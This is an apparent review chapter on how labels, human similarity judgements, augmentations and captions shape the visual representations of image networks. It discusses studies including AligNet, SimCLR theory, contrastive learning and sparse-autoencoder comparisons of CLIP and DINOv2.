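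Adding two entries to each target, one for "dog" and one for "vehicle", gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The two dogs still differ in two places, but a dog and the lorry differ in four, so their distance is √4 = 2.

Soft targets can express the same relation with only the original three labels, by dividing the target's total of 1 among several classes. For example, the targets could be (0.8, 0.2, 0) for a poodle, (0.2, 0.8, 0) for a terrier and (0, 0, 1) for a lorry.

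| Pair | One-hot | With "dog" and "vehicle" | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle and terrier | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Poodle and lorry | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Terrier and lorry | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.30 |

A network trained on one-hot labels may still represent poodles and terriers similarly, because they look alike. The experiments with merged CIFAR-10 classes showed that similarities between photographs shape a representation even when the labels don't reflect them. Experiments need to test how much related labels add to this effect.

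### Adding basic-level labels

Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category, "poodle" a subordinate one and "mammal" a superordinate one. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, treated ImageNet's 1,000 classes as subordinate labels and grouped them under 308 basic-level labels. They compared four versions of InceptionV3, an image network. Two learned from a single set of labels. The other two started with one set and then trained on both, with the loss

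L = ½ L_basic + ½ L_subordinate

This second stage trained only the last block of layers. Peterson and colleagues then compared how similar the networks and people found the same images. People had rated all 7,140 pairs of 120 images from 0 to 10 for similarity. The table shows how much of the variation in these ratings each network's similarities explained.

| Training | R² |
|---|---|
| Subordinate labels | 0.38 |
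| Basic labels | 0.57 |
| Basic labels, then both | 0.41 |
| Subordinate labels, then both | 0.57 |

Adding basic labels to a network trained on subordinate labels raised its fit to human similarity judgements from 0.38 to 0.57. But adding subordinate labels to a network trained on basic labels lowered the fit from 0.57 to 0.41, even though the second stage used the same loss. The labels added second seem to have affected the final geometry more than those learned first. The architecture also matters, since earlier work with a different network reached a similar fit using subordinate labels alone.

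In t-SNE plots, the subordinate network split dogs into several clusters, while the basic network grouped them into one. The basic network's representations formed a clear hierarchy with three main branches: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. None of the labels named the distinction between natural and artificial. Dogs probably had their own branch because they make up more than 10% of ImageNet.

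Peterson and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which people see a Dalmatian called a "dax" and decide what else is a dax. People often include other breeds of dog, but less often after seeing three Dalmatians. In the simulation, the probability of extending the word to an image was proportional to e^(−nd), where d is the image's distance from the average example and n is the number of examples. Networks trained with basic labels extended the word to other breeds much as people did, while the network trained with subordinate labels hardly did. The narrowing after three examples is weaker evidence of a human-like representation, because multiplying the distance by n tends to produce it in any network.

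### Superordinate labels and the odd-one-out task

In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) tested broader labels on small, identical convolutional networks. Their photographs showed 30 basic-level categories, three from each of ten superordinate categories such as mammals, fruit, vehicles and tools. One network learned only the basic labels and another only the superordinate ones. Two more learned both sets of labels in sequence.

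The superordinate network retained much of the detail that its labels left out. A linear classifier fitted to its representations identified the 30 basic categories with 80% accuracy, compared with 87% for the network trained on those categories. If the representations had encoded only the superordinate category, guessing among its three members would have given about 31%.

To compare the networks with people, Ahn and colleagues showed 51 participants three objects at a time and asked which was the most different. They collected 9,697 answers to 1,820 triplets. Each network's answer was the object whose average representation was least similar to the other two. The table shows how often the answers of networks trained on one kind of label matched people's answers.

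| Objects in the triplet | Basic labels | Superordinate labels |
|---|---|---|
| All from one superordinate category (lemon, orange, banana) | 56% | 59% |
| Two from one, one from another (lemon, orange, minivan) | 87% | about 90% |
| All from different ones (orangutan, minivan, lemon) | 59% | 63% |

Always giving people's most frequent answer would have scored 92% on the second kind of triplet and 80% on the third. The superordinate network's high score on the second kind is unsurprising, because superordinate labels directly teach the distinction it needs. The third kind is more informative, because no label specified whether an orangutan is more like a lemon or a minivan. The networks trained on both kinds of label did about as well as the superordinate network on the third kind. They scored 62% on the first kind, but the differences between networks on that kind were not statistically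 significant.

The networks ranked differently when compared with brain activity than with human similarity judgements. The superordinate network's similarities correlated least with those in three people's visual cortex, averaging 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the basic network and 0.54 for the one that learned superordinate labels before basic ones. Only the difference between 0.42 and 0.54 was statistically significant.

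The network that learned superordinate labels first was also the most robust to noise and blur. On shifted, rotated or unusually bright pictures, however, it often did no better than the basic network or the one that learned the labels in the opposite order. Even the best network lost about half its accuracy under changes that people barely notice.

Related labels may not explain this robustness. Ahn and colleagues also trained a network on meaningless groups, one of which contained flutes, lemons and lions, before teaching it the basic labels. Sometimes it was as robust as the network that began with real superordinate categories. Arbitrary groups may force a network to learn about each member separately, as they did for the merged CIFAR-10 classes. The two-stage networks also had a second round of training, which might improve robustness by itself.

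Training without labels gave mixed results. A large SimCLR network was more robust than the supervised networks to everything except speckled noise, but it had a more complex architecture and was trained on far more images. When Ahn and colleagues matched these factors, SimCLR and an autoencoder both did far worse than the supervised networks.

### Human-like similarities from eight flat labels

A network can learn human-like similarities without any hierarchy in its labels. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner split ImageNet at the median along each of CLIP's three strongest directions of variation, which gave eight classes. They trained a network from scratch on these one-hot labels, then compared its similarities with those implied by 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS, a collection covering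 1,854 kinds of object.

The eight-class network matched human similarity judgements better than the same architecture trained on 1,000 classes. It also surpassed every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINO models. An eight-class version trained on about 1% of the images beat the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

These labels came from CLIP, so they might have passed on some of what CLIP had learned. But eight handmade classes, formed by combining three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor), also gave a better match to brain activity than 1,000 classes did. Labels based on raw pixel values gave a poor match, so broad classes work only if they divide the images in a suitable way.

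Eight one-hot labels are equally far apart, but each covers many related objects, so training on them brings the network's representations of those objects closer together. People's judgements in THINGS mostly compare very different objects, so a network that emphasises broad distinctions has an advantage. The eight-class network had the higher score for 82% of the objects and in all ten broad categories. But each object's score depends on its similarity to every other object, most of which belong to other categories, so these results aren't evidence that the network distinguishes breeds of dog as people do.

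### How AligNet uses human judgements

Researchers can also train networks directly on human similarity judgements, but these are expensive to collect. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used a limited set of judgements to generate a much larger set, called AligNet.

They began with a teacher, SigLIP, which had learned to match images with text. They froze its weights and fitted a linear map to its representations, x′ = Wx + b, using the choices from THINGS. The similarity of two images is S_ij = x′_i · x′_j. For images i, j and k, the teacher's probability that i and j are the closest pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

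q_ij = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

If a poodle and a terrier have a similarity of 2, and each dog has a similarity of 0 to a lorry, the probability that the lorry is the odd one out is e²/(e² + 2) ≈ 0.79.

A single human choice is a one-hot target for these three probabilities. It hides any disagreement between people, so Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced the choices with soft targets p, estimated by a statistical model of the whole dataset. They fitted the map by minimising

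Σ p ln(p/q) + λ‖W − wI‖²

averaged over the triplets, where w is the mean of W's diagonal entries. The penalty keeps W close to a uniform rescaling, which preserves the teacher's fine distinctions. Agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the estimated ceiling of 66.7%.

Next, they ran the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through the adjusted teacher and sorted them into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to compute the three probabilities for each triplet.

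Finally, they fine-tuned other pretrained networks to reproduce these probabilities. These included networks trained on class labels, captions, image-text matching and self-supervised tasks. A penalty on changes to the weights kept each network close to its original state.

Fine-tuning the students directly on THINGS almost always made them worse at recognising ImageNet classes from one example, and they still agreed with people on THINGS less than the AligNet students did. The students apparently overfitted because they had only 1,854 images to learn from.

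### The Levels dataset

The triplets in THINGS mostly show very different objects, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a second dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Its coarse triplets show images from three different categories, its fine triplets show three images from one category, and its class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet. The human noise ceiling is the average rate at which one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

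The preprint of the study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), lists the scores of seven students, and the table gives the lowest and highest.

| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
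| Class-boundary | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% | 89.21% |

The main text of the published article gives the best class-boundary score as 93.24%, but 94.24% is probably right, because it fits the reported relative improvement of 0.62%. Either way, this score shows little about the effect of AligNet, since the same network, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, had already reached 93.67% without it. On coarse triplets, AligNet raised that network's score from 35.45%, barely above guessing, to 68.60%.

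The ceiling measures how well one person predicts the majority's judgement. Individuals have their own quirks, so a network that has learned the typical answer can score above the ceiling without understanding similarity better than people do.

AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it.

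Levels also provides evidence on whether training with fewer classes gives more human-like similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested networks trained on Ecoset, which has about as many images as ImageNet but only 565 classes. They concluded that these networks matched people less well than ImageNet-trained networks in most settings, probably because Ecoset has fewer classes. On coarse triplets, however, three of the four architectures did better with Ecoset, as Mehta and Bonner's results would predict. Because the two datasets contain different images, the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of the labels.

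### Effects on other tasks

The AligNet students also improved at tasks that didn't involve similarity judgements. Given one labelled example per class, they classified images better than before in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. They generalised better from some subclasses to others, as when a network learns "dog" from Dalmatians and has to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

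Much of this benefit came from the teacher's existing knowledge. When Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a control without first fitting the teacher to human choices, the students still showed most of the improvement in one-shot classification. Fitting the teacher added a small but consistent gain.

### New features or rearranged ones

Human judgements could teach a network new features or change the strength of features it already had. Better one-shot classification doesn't show which happened. Suppose one unit is +1 for animals and −1 for plants, and another is +3 for a leafy background and −3 for sand. The only labelled examples are a lizard on leaves, at (1, 3), and a cactus on sand, at (−1, −3). A dog on sand, at (1, −3), is 6 away from the lizard but only 2 from the cactus, so the network classifies it as a plant. If the first unit becomes five times as strong, the distances become 6 and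 10, and the network classifies the dog correctly. The network has gained no information, and a linear probe would have separated animals from plants perfectly before the change.

A better test is to freeze a student and fit only a linear map to THINGS, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with the teacher. The map can only strengthen, weaken or mix directions that the last layer already has. The table shows agreement with people on coarse triplets.

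| Student and original training | Original | Linear map only | Teacher not fitted to people | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.10% | 40.96% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| DINOv1, ImageNet images | 52.44% | 57.82% | 55.86% | 65.70% |
| DINOv2, larger image collection | 57.38% | 66.09% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
| CapPa, captioning | 42.99% | 66.73% | 53.55% | 66.06% |
| SigLIP, image-text matching | 46.88% | 68.17% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

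For CapPa and SigLIP, the linear map achieved essentially all of the improvement. Their representations already contained the information needed to match people on these triplets, but other directions were stronger. For ViT-B, the map achieved only about 15% of the improvement, so its last layer may have lacked some of that information in a linearly decodable form. Class labels could have this effect if they had pushed the layer towards neural collapse. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because the map achieved only about 40% of the improvement for DINOv1, which learned from the same images without labels.

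The map may also have failed because it had only 1,854 images to learn from, while full AligNet training used more than a million. Fitting the map to the AligNet triplets would show whether ViT-B's features or the small dataset limited it.

Peterson and colleagues' results also suggest rearrangement. Changing only the last block of their subordinate network was enough to reach the higher fit, so the earlier layers must already have carried enough information for that fit. But the last block is nonlinear and could have computed new features from that information.

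Measurements of the AligNet students show that feature strengths changed. In ViT-B, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds before AligNet training, and closer to those of other animals after it. The first few principal components also explained more of the variance than before, and broad categories such as animals and food separated along them. These changes were largest in the later layers.

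AligNet also seems to have done more than rescale features. A linear classifier with plenty of training data can compensate for any invertible linear change, yet classifiers fitted to the frozen students improved by an average of 2.6 points on several versions of the ImageNet test. Rescaling could still explain some of this improvement, because some of these versions contain unusual images, and feature strengths can affect which features a classifier relies on when the images change. Probing for properties such as "animal" before and after fine-tuning would show more directly whether they became easier to decode or only explained more of the variance.

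Similarity judgements can create features in a network that has none. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a vision transformer from random weights on the AligNet triplets alone. It did almost as well as the pretrained students on THINGS and on some tests of generalisation between subclasses. But it learned broad distinctions and not enough of the finer ones, so it reached only about 27% in one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

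Linear maps can make networks look more human than they are. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that fitting such maps to THINGS choices moved every network's geometry towards the human one, and some networks that had started far from it shifted a lot. The network that fits best after this adjustment may not be the one that most resembles people, so comparisons of training regimes should report similarity both before and after fitting.

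### What human-like geometry costs

Aligning a network with human judgements about very different objects can make it worse at finer distinctions. The linear map raised the small ImageNet-trained transformer's agreement on coarse triplets from 40.1% to 46.3%, but lowered it on fine triplets from 51.3% to 43.4%. With full AligNet training, no student ended up worse on fine triplets.

AligNet caused smaller drops in performance on other tests. SigLIP became slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions. The newer SigLIP2 gained little or lost accuracy on unusual images, perhaps because it had less to learn from a teacher based on the older model. DINOv1 became worse at judging which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original.

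The effects of fine-tuning on human similarity judgements also vary outside object recognition. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) used people's judgements of social similarity to fine-tune video networks. One network went from explaining 4.3% of the variation in human judgements to explaining 16.0%, against a noise ceiling of 21.3%, with no loss in recognising actions. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) used similarity judgements to fine-tune networks that predict a person's brain activity from an image. This brought the networks closer to people's judgements but could make their predictions of brain activity less accurate. The loss was small for some participants and larger for others, but the gains in agreement were much larger in relative terms.

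Human similarity judgements also don't form a single geometry that a model could copy. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that these judgements may differ between individuals and cultures, and that they contain errors and contradictions. Their method gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, but people's judgements depend on context. People may judge a red apple and a red car to be alike beside a green car when colour matters, but not when they are looking for something to eat. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that models match people's judgements better when the models take context into account.

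## Training without class labels

Self-supervised training needs no class labels or similarity judgements, but people still influence which differences between pictures the network ignores. They do this by choosing how SimCLR alters pictures or which captions CLIP trains on.

### Two views of one photograph

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, train SimCLR on batches of N pictures. Each picture gives two altered copies, or views. The network turns each view into a representation h, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter vector z. If i and j are views of the same picture, the loss for i is

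ℓᵢⱼ = −ln [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other 2N − 1 views in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity matter. This is the usual classification loss, except that the right answer is "the other view of this picture" instead of a class.

Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn and one of a red bus, and each is cropped and recoloured to make two views. The crops can differ a lot because a typical setting, described in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), keeps anywhere from 8% to 100% of the picture. In the first dog view, the dog is on the right and everything looks blue, while in the second it is on the left and everything looks orange. One of the two bus views is also blue.

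A network that represents only shape might give the two dog views a similarity of 0.9, and the dog and the bus a similarity of 0.1. With τ = 0.5, its loss on the first dog view is 0.34. A network that represents only colour might instead give the blue dog and the blue bus a similarity of 0.9, and the other two pairs 0.1. Its loss would be 1.94, which is worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving all three candidates the same similarity. Without the colour distortion, both dog views would be brown and green, and the colour network would also reach 0.34, so training would put little pressure on it to represent shape. Cropping discourages reliance on position in the same way, because the dog's place in the frame differs between the views.

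Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of a crop's colours is often enough to tell which picture it came from, and they suggest that networks exploit this when cropping is the only alteration. Increasing colour distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Colour distortion works poorly without cropping. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites a probe accuracy of 18.8% for colour distortion alone and 56.3% for the two together.

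Information that the loss makes useless may disappear only near the network's output. Chen and colleagues added rotation to the alterations used in training, then tried to predict each picture's rotation from the network's activity. They succeeded 67.6% of the time from h, the projection head's input, but only 25.6% of the time from z, its output, where guessing gives 25%. Researchers normally discard the projection head after training and use h, so they keep much of the information that the loss made useless.

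### What the augmentations preserve

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves which properties the learned features retain after this kind of training, under idealised conditions. It models a picture as x = f(c, s), where the content c consists of the properties that augmentation never changes and the style s of those it may change. Only the augmentation determines whether a property is content or style. If it alters colours, then colour is style, even if someone later wants to use the network to identify birds by their plumage.

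The network g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the altered picture and H is the entropy, which is highest when the representations spread evenly over the available space. The first term is zero only if changes in style leave the representation alone. The second rewards the network for keeping as much variation as it can, and content is the only variation left. The theorem states that the best solution is an invertible function of c, so it contains all of the content and no separate information about style. SimCLR's loss approaches this one as the number of other pictures in the comparison grows.

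The proof needs several assumptions:

- The picture determines its properties, and f and its inverse are smooth.
- The properties are continuous, and their probability density is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style property has some chance of changing, and its possible changes include all sufficiently small ones.
- The representation has exactly as many dimensions as the content.
- There is unlimited data, and training finds the best solution.

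Probing results are harder to interpret when style depends on content. If poodles in a dataset are mostly white, for example, a probe can predict coat colour from a representation of breed. In simulations, the learned representation explained at least 98% of the variance in content. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when the style properties were independent and always changed, but 80% when style depended on content and each property changed three-quarters of the time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee linear decodability, because the invertible function can be strongly nonlinear.

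Von Kügelgen's group then trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the kind of object (chance is 0.14) and the share of variance explained for the other properties.

| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
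|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The augmentations clearly determine how much the network keeps about hue. They don't change the kind of object, such as a teapot or a hare, so it should count as content under every augmentation. Yet with crops alone, the network barely learned it. The background hue was enough to match the views. When the researchers generated the second picture from a changed scene, instead of editing the finished picture, the accuracy for the kind of object was 1.00 every time. They suggest that edits such as colour distortion introduce variation that the theory doesn't allow for, and that real training may not find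 the best solution.

The result for position also matches the theory only partly. Large crops nearly removed information about position when the network could rely on colour, but with colour distortion added, the representation explained 59% of the variance in position. Some of this may be indirect, since position in this dataset depends on the kind of object.

### Self-distillation and captions

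The DINO family of vision models, from Meta, learns by self-distillation. A student network and a teacher network see different views of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights and are not trained by gradient descent. As in SimCLR, the choice of views determines which differences the student should ignore, but DINO doesn't push apart the outputs for different pictures. The two networks would match perfectly if they gave the same output for every picture, so DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider it an open question whether related methods without negative pairs also maximise entropy, so their theorem may not apply to DINO.

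DINO training often gives the student network a small crop of an image and the teacher network a large one, which rewards the student for inferring the whole from a part. DINOv2 also hides patches of the student's image and trains the student to match the teacher's output for each hidden patch. This encourages the student to keep local detail in a way that matching whole images would not.

In CLIP, the second view of a picture is its caption. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* writes SimCLR's loss and CLIP's in the same form, but in CLIP zⱼ comes from a text network. The properties worth representing are those that help match a picture to its caption. For "a wet dog shaking itself on a beach", these include the beach and the shaking, but not which way the dog is facing. Which properties help also depends on the other captions in the batch, because "dog" is enough if no other picture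 in the batch contains a dog.

### Contrastive training with and without labels

In contrastive training with labels, two views match if they come from the same class, even if they come from different pictures. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analysed both versions with the loss

−2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

where f(x) is the network's output, or embedding, x⁺ is a matching view and x⁻ is any view. The theory covers a linear network, f(x) = Wx + b. Each picture contains a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise. The augmentation replaces the noise and leaves everything else alone.

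When training uses class labels, every solution with the lowest loss gives all the training pictures of dogs the same embedding. Such a solution may still separate fluffy dogs from other dogs in new pictures. The input has far more dimensions than there are training pictures, so the network can respond to fluffiness and use the noise in each training picture to cancel that response. New pictures have different noise, so the cancellation fails and a linear classifier can detect fluffiness from the embedding almost perfectly. But cancelling the response this way requires larger weights. The solution with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution, doesn't respond to fluffiness if the feature averages zero over the data, and a linear classifier then does no better than chance. If the average isn't zero, a small response remains and shrinks as the dataset grows.

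Xue and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can learn the subclass feature early in training. Gradient descent first strengthens the response to the dominant direction in the class averages, and a subclass feature whose average is large enough is part of that direction. In a simulation with three-dimensional embeddings, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated after 45 epochs, but the two subclasses of each class later merged.

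A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. A linear classifier's accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses never dropped. Some of the finer classes, including roads, rockets and the sea, reached about 80% before declining. The network had therefore learned subclass features and then lost them, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use. The loss was only partial, because label-based training still scored 26.1% on the finer classes in the final comparison, and a network that knew only the superclass could score at most 20% by guessing among its five members.

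Xue and colleagues conjecture that simplicity bias causes the unlearning. They proved that the minimum-norm solution lacks the subclass feature, but not that gradient descent reaches it. By contrast, the ordinary classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes kept the subclasses separate for 1,000 epochs. Contrastive training with labels directly pulls members of a class together, which may make it more likely to erase the differences between them, though the arbitrary grouping of the merged classes could also explain why the results differ.

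### How easy features suppress class features

Without labels, a network may learn an irrelevant feature in place of the class feature. An embedding with few dimensions can't hold every feature, and Xue and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution keeps those with the largest variance. Suppose two background features have variances of 0.9 and 0.7, fluffiness has 0.6, and the difference between dogs and cats has 0.5. The constant part of the embedding counts as a fifth entry, with a value of 1. Five dimensions can hold all of these, but with four, the minimum-norm solution drops the difference between dogs and cats, although other solutions with the same loss keep it.

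To test this, they added a channel of random bits to each picture and kept the bits the same in both views. The bits help to identify the picture but carry no information about its class. Adding more bits made it harder for networks to learn handwritten digits, and larger embeddings reduced this effect. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, increasing the network's width setting from 4 to 128 raised accuracy from 23.5% to 57.4% on the 20 superclasses and from 11.7% to 38.5% on the 100 classes. However, this setting widens the network as well as its embedding, so some of the gain may come from greater capacity.

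A larger embedding doesn't help if the augmentation preserves the wrong feature. In another theorem, almost every picture has its own irrelevant feature, which the augmentation leaves intact while slightly disturbing the class feature. The minimum-norm solution then fails to represent the class feature, however many dimensions the embedding has. Xue and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which colourful backgrounds suppressed the learning of the digits in front of them, especially without colour distortion. As in the example of the dog and the bus, the remedy is to use augmentation that disrupts the easy feature.

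They also combined the two losses, weighting the one with labels by β and the one without by 1 − β. They proved that the minimum-norm solution for the combined loss can keep both the class and the subclass feature in cases where each loss alone would drop one of them. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with a random bit, using β = 0.8 for the combined loss.

| Training | 100 classes | 20 superclasses |
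|---|---|---|
| With labels | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Without labels | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Combined | 35.7% | 63.9% |

Training without labels preserved finer distinctions than training with labels did, but it preserved broad ones less well. On the 100 classes, combining the two gained only 1.6 points over training without labels. Without the random bit, the combination scored 41.4%, compared with 26.1% for training with labels.

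### Features found in CLIP but not in DINOv2

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders with 24,576 dictionary items to the activations of CLIP and DINOv2 on ImageNet images. They then looked at the images that activated each item most.

CLIP has a feature for Brazil that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A feature for Germany responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest, but not to the Belgian flag. A third responds to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV. CLIP also has a feature for crashes, which responds to photographs of wrecked cars and planes and to cartoons of collisions.

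Stevens and colleagues found no comparable items in DINOv2. The closest match for Brazil responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. For crashes, they found items for particular visual patterns, such as crumpled metal, but none that covered both photographs and cartoons.

This is good evidence that CLIP has these features and weaker evidence that DINOv2 lacks them. The researchers searched by hand, starting from items they had noticed in CLIP, and a dictionary can miss a feature or split it among several items. A linear probe for "Brazil" on DINOv2's activity would be a stronger test. Some CLIP items do affect a classifier's output, since suppressing one for blue feathers changed the classifier's answer from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", but that experiment didn't test the items for countries.

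DINOv2 can learn broad categories without captions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate an item together make up a category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. In one late layer, 90 items exactly matched a category of several classes. These categories included whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and a group containing both sharks and rays. Members of such categories tend to look alike, whereas a flag and a beach pavement share little except their country. Captions may therefore matter most for features that link things by association rather than appearance.

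The models also differ in how many items are active at once. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an average of about 5 per picture for CLIP, 9 for DINOv2 and 8 for I-JEPA, which is also self-supervised. CLIP's average may be lower because captions mention only a few things in each picture, but the three models also learned from different data.

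### Captions or different data

The same problem affects the comparison by Stevens and colleagues. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures selected in a different way, so CLIP may have seen more Brazilian flags.

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* removed this difference by training every method on COCO's photographs, with the same type of image network and the same image alterations. The table gives linear probes' accuracy on COCO's own objects and their average accuracy on new tasks.

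| Training signal | COCO objects | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 90.6% | 47.2% |
| Altered pictures (SimCLR) | 89.0% | 56.0% |
| One caption per picture (CLIP) | 88.4% | 57.5% |
| A random choice of five captions (CLIP) | 89.8% | 61.3% |

Captions change what a network learns from the same pictures, but a single caption per picture gave only a small advantage over SimCLR. Complete and consistent captions worked better. When the researchers generated captions from COCO's object labels, accuracy on new tasks was 59.2% if each caption listed every object and always used the same word for each kind of object. Accuracy fell to 57.7% if captions left objects out, and to 56.6% if the words varied as well.

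When trained on only 100,000 pictures from either of two web collections, CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, did worse than SimCLR, which learns from images alone. In one of the collections, YFCC, the captions are the titles people gave their photographs on Flickr, which seldom describe what the picture plainly shows. CLIP needed about five times as many examples from YFCC as from COCO to do equally well. When a captioning model wrote new descriptions for the web pictures, CLIP did as well with them as with COCO, so the original captions had been the problem.

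Some of the difference between CLIP and label training does not come from language. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that CLIP favoured common classes less than a label-trained network did, even when its captions were templates that added little to the class name. Limiting the label-trained network to a sample of the possible labels during training closed part of this gap. CLIP has a similar restriction because it compares each picture only with the captions in the current batch.

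None of these controlled studies looked for particular features such as "Brazil". Captions affected the probe results even when the pictures were held fixed, so captions probably contribute to CLIP's country features, but how much is unknown. Training CLIP and DINO networks on the same captioned photographs and fitting sparse autoencoders to both would help answer this.

### How well people understand the features

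Stevens and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how understandable a typical item is. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (May 2026) measured this for six vision transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from class labels. The other four were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all the same size as ViT-B.

The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to each model's final representation and selected the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 ImageNet pictures. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic picture designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture, and their clicks were used to calculate a localizability score, for which chance is 50. Others described the feature in their own words.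 Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the feature's pictures, for which chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
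| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four newer models of its size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's items, even though they were worst at locating those items and agreed least about their meaning. Training on captions didn't guarantee understandable items either, since SigLIP also learned from text and scored poorly throughout.

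The selection may favour the label-trained models. Colin and colleagues fitted every autoencoder to ImageNet pictures and picked features for their role in predicting ImageNet classes, which is close to what ViT-S and ViT-B had learned to do. DINOv2 may have clear features that serve other purposes. The newer models also differ from ViT-B in both training data and training signal, so the gap can't be attributed to the absence of labels alone.

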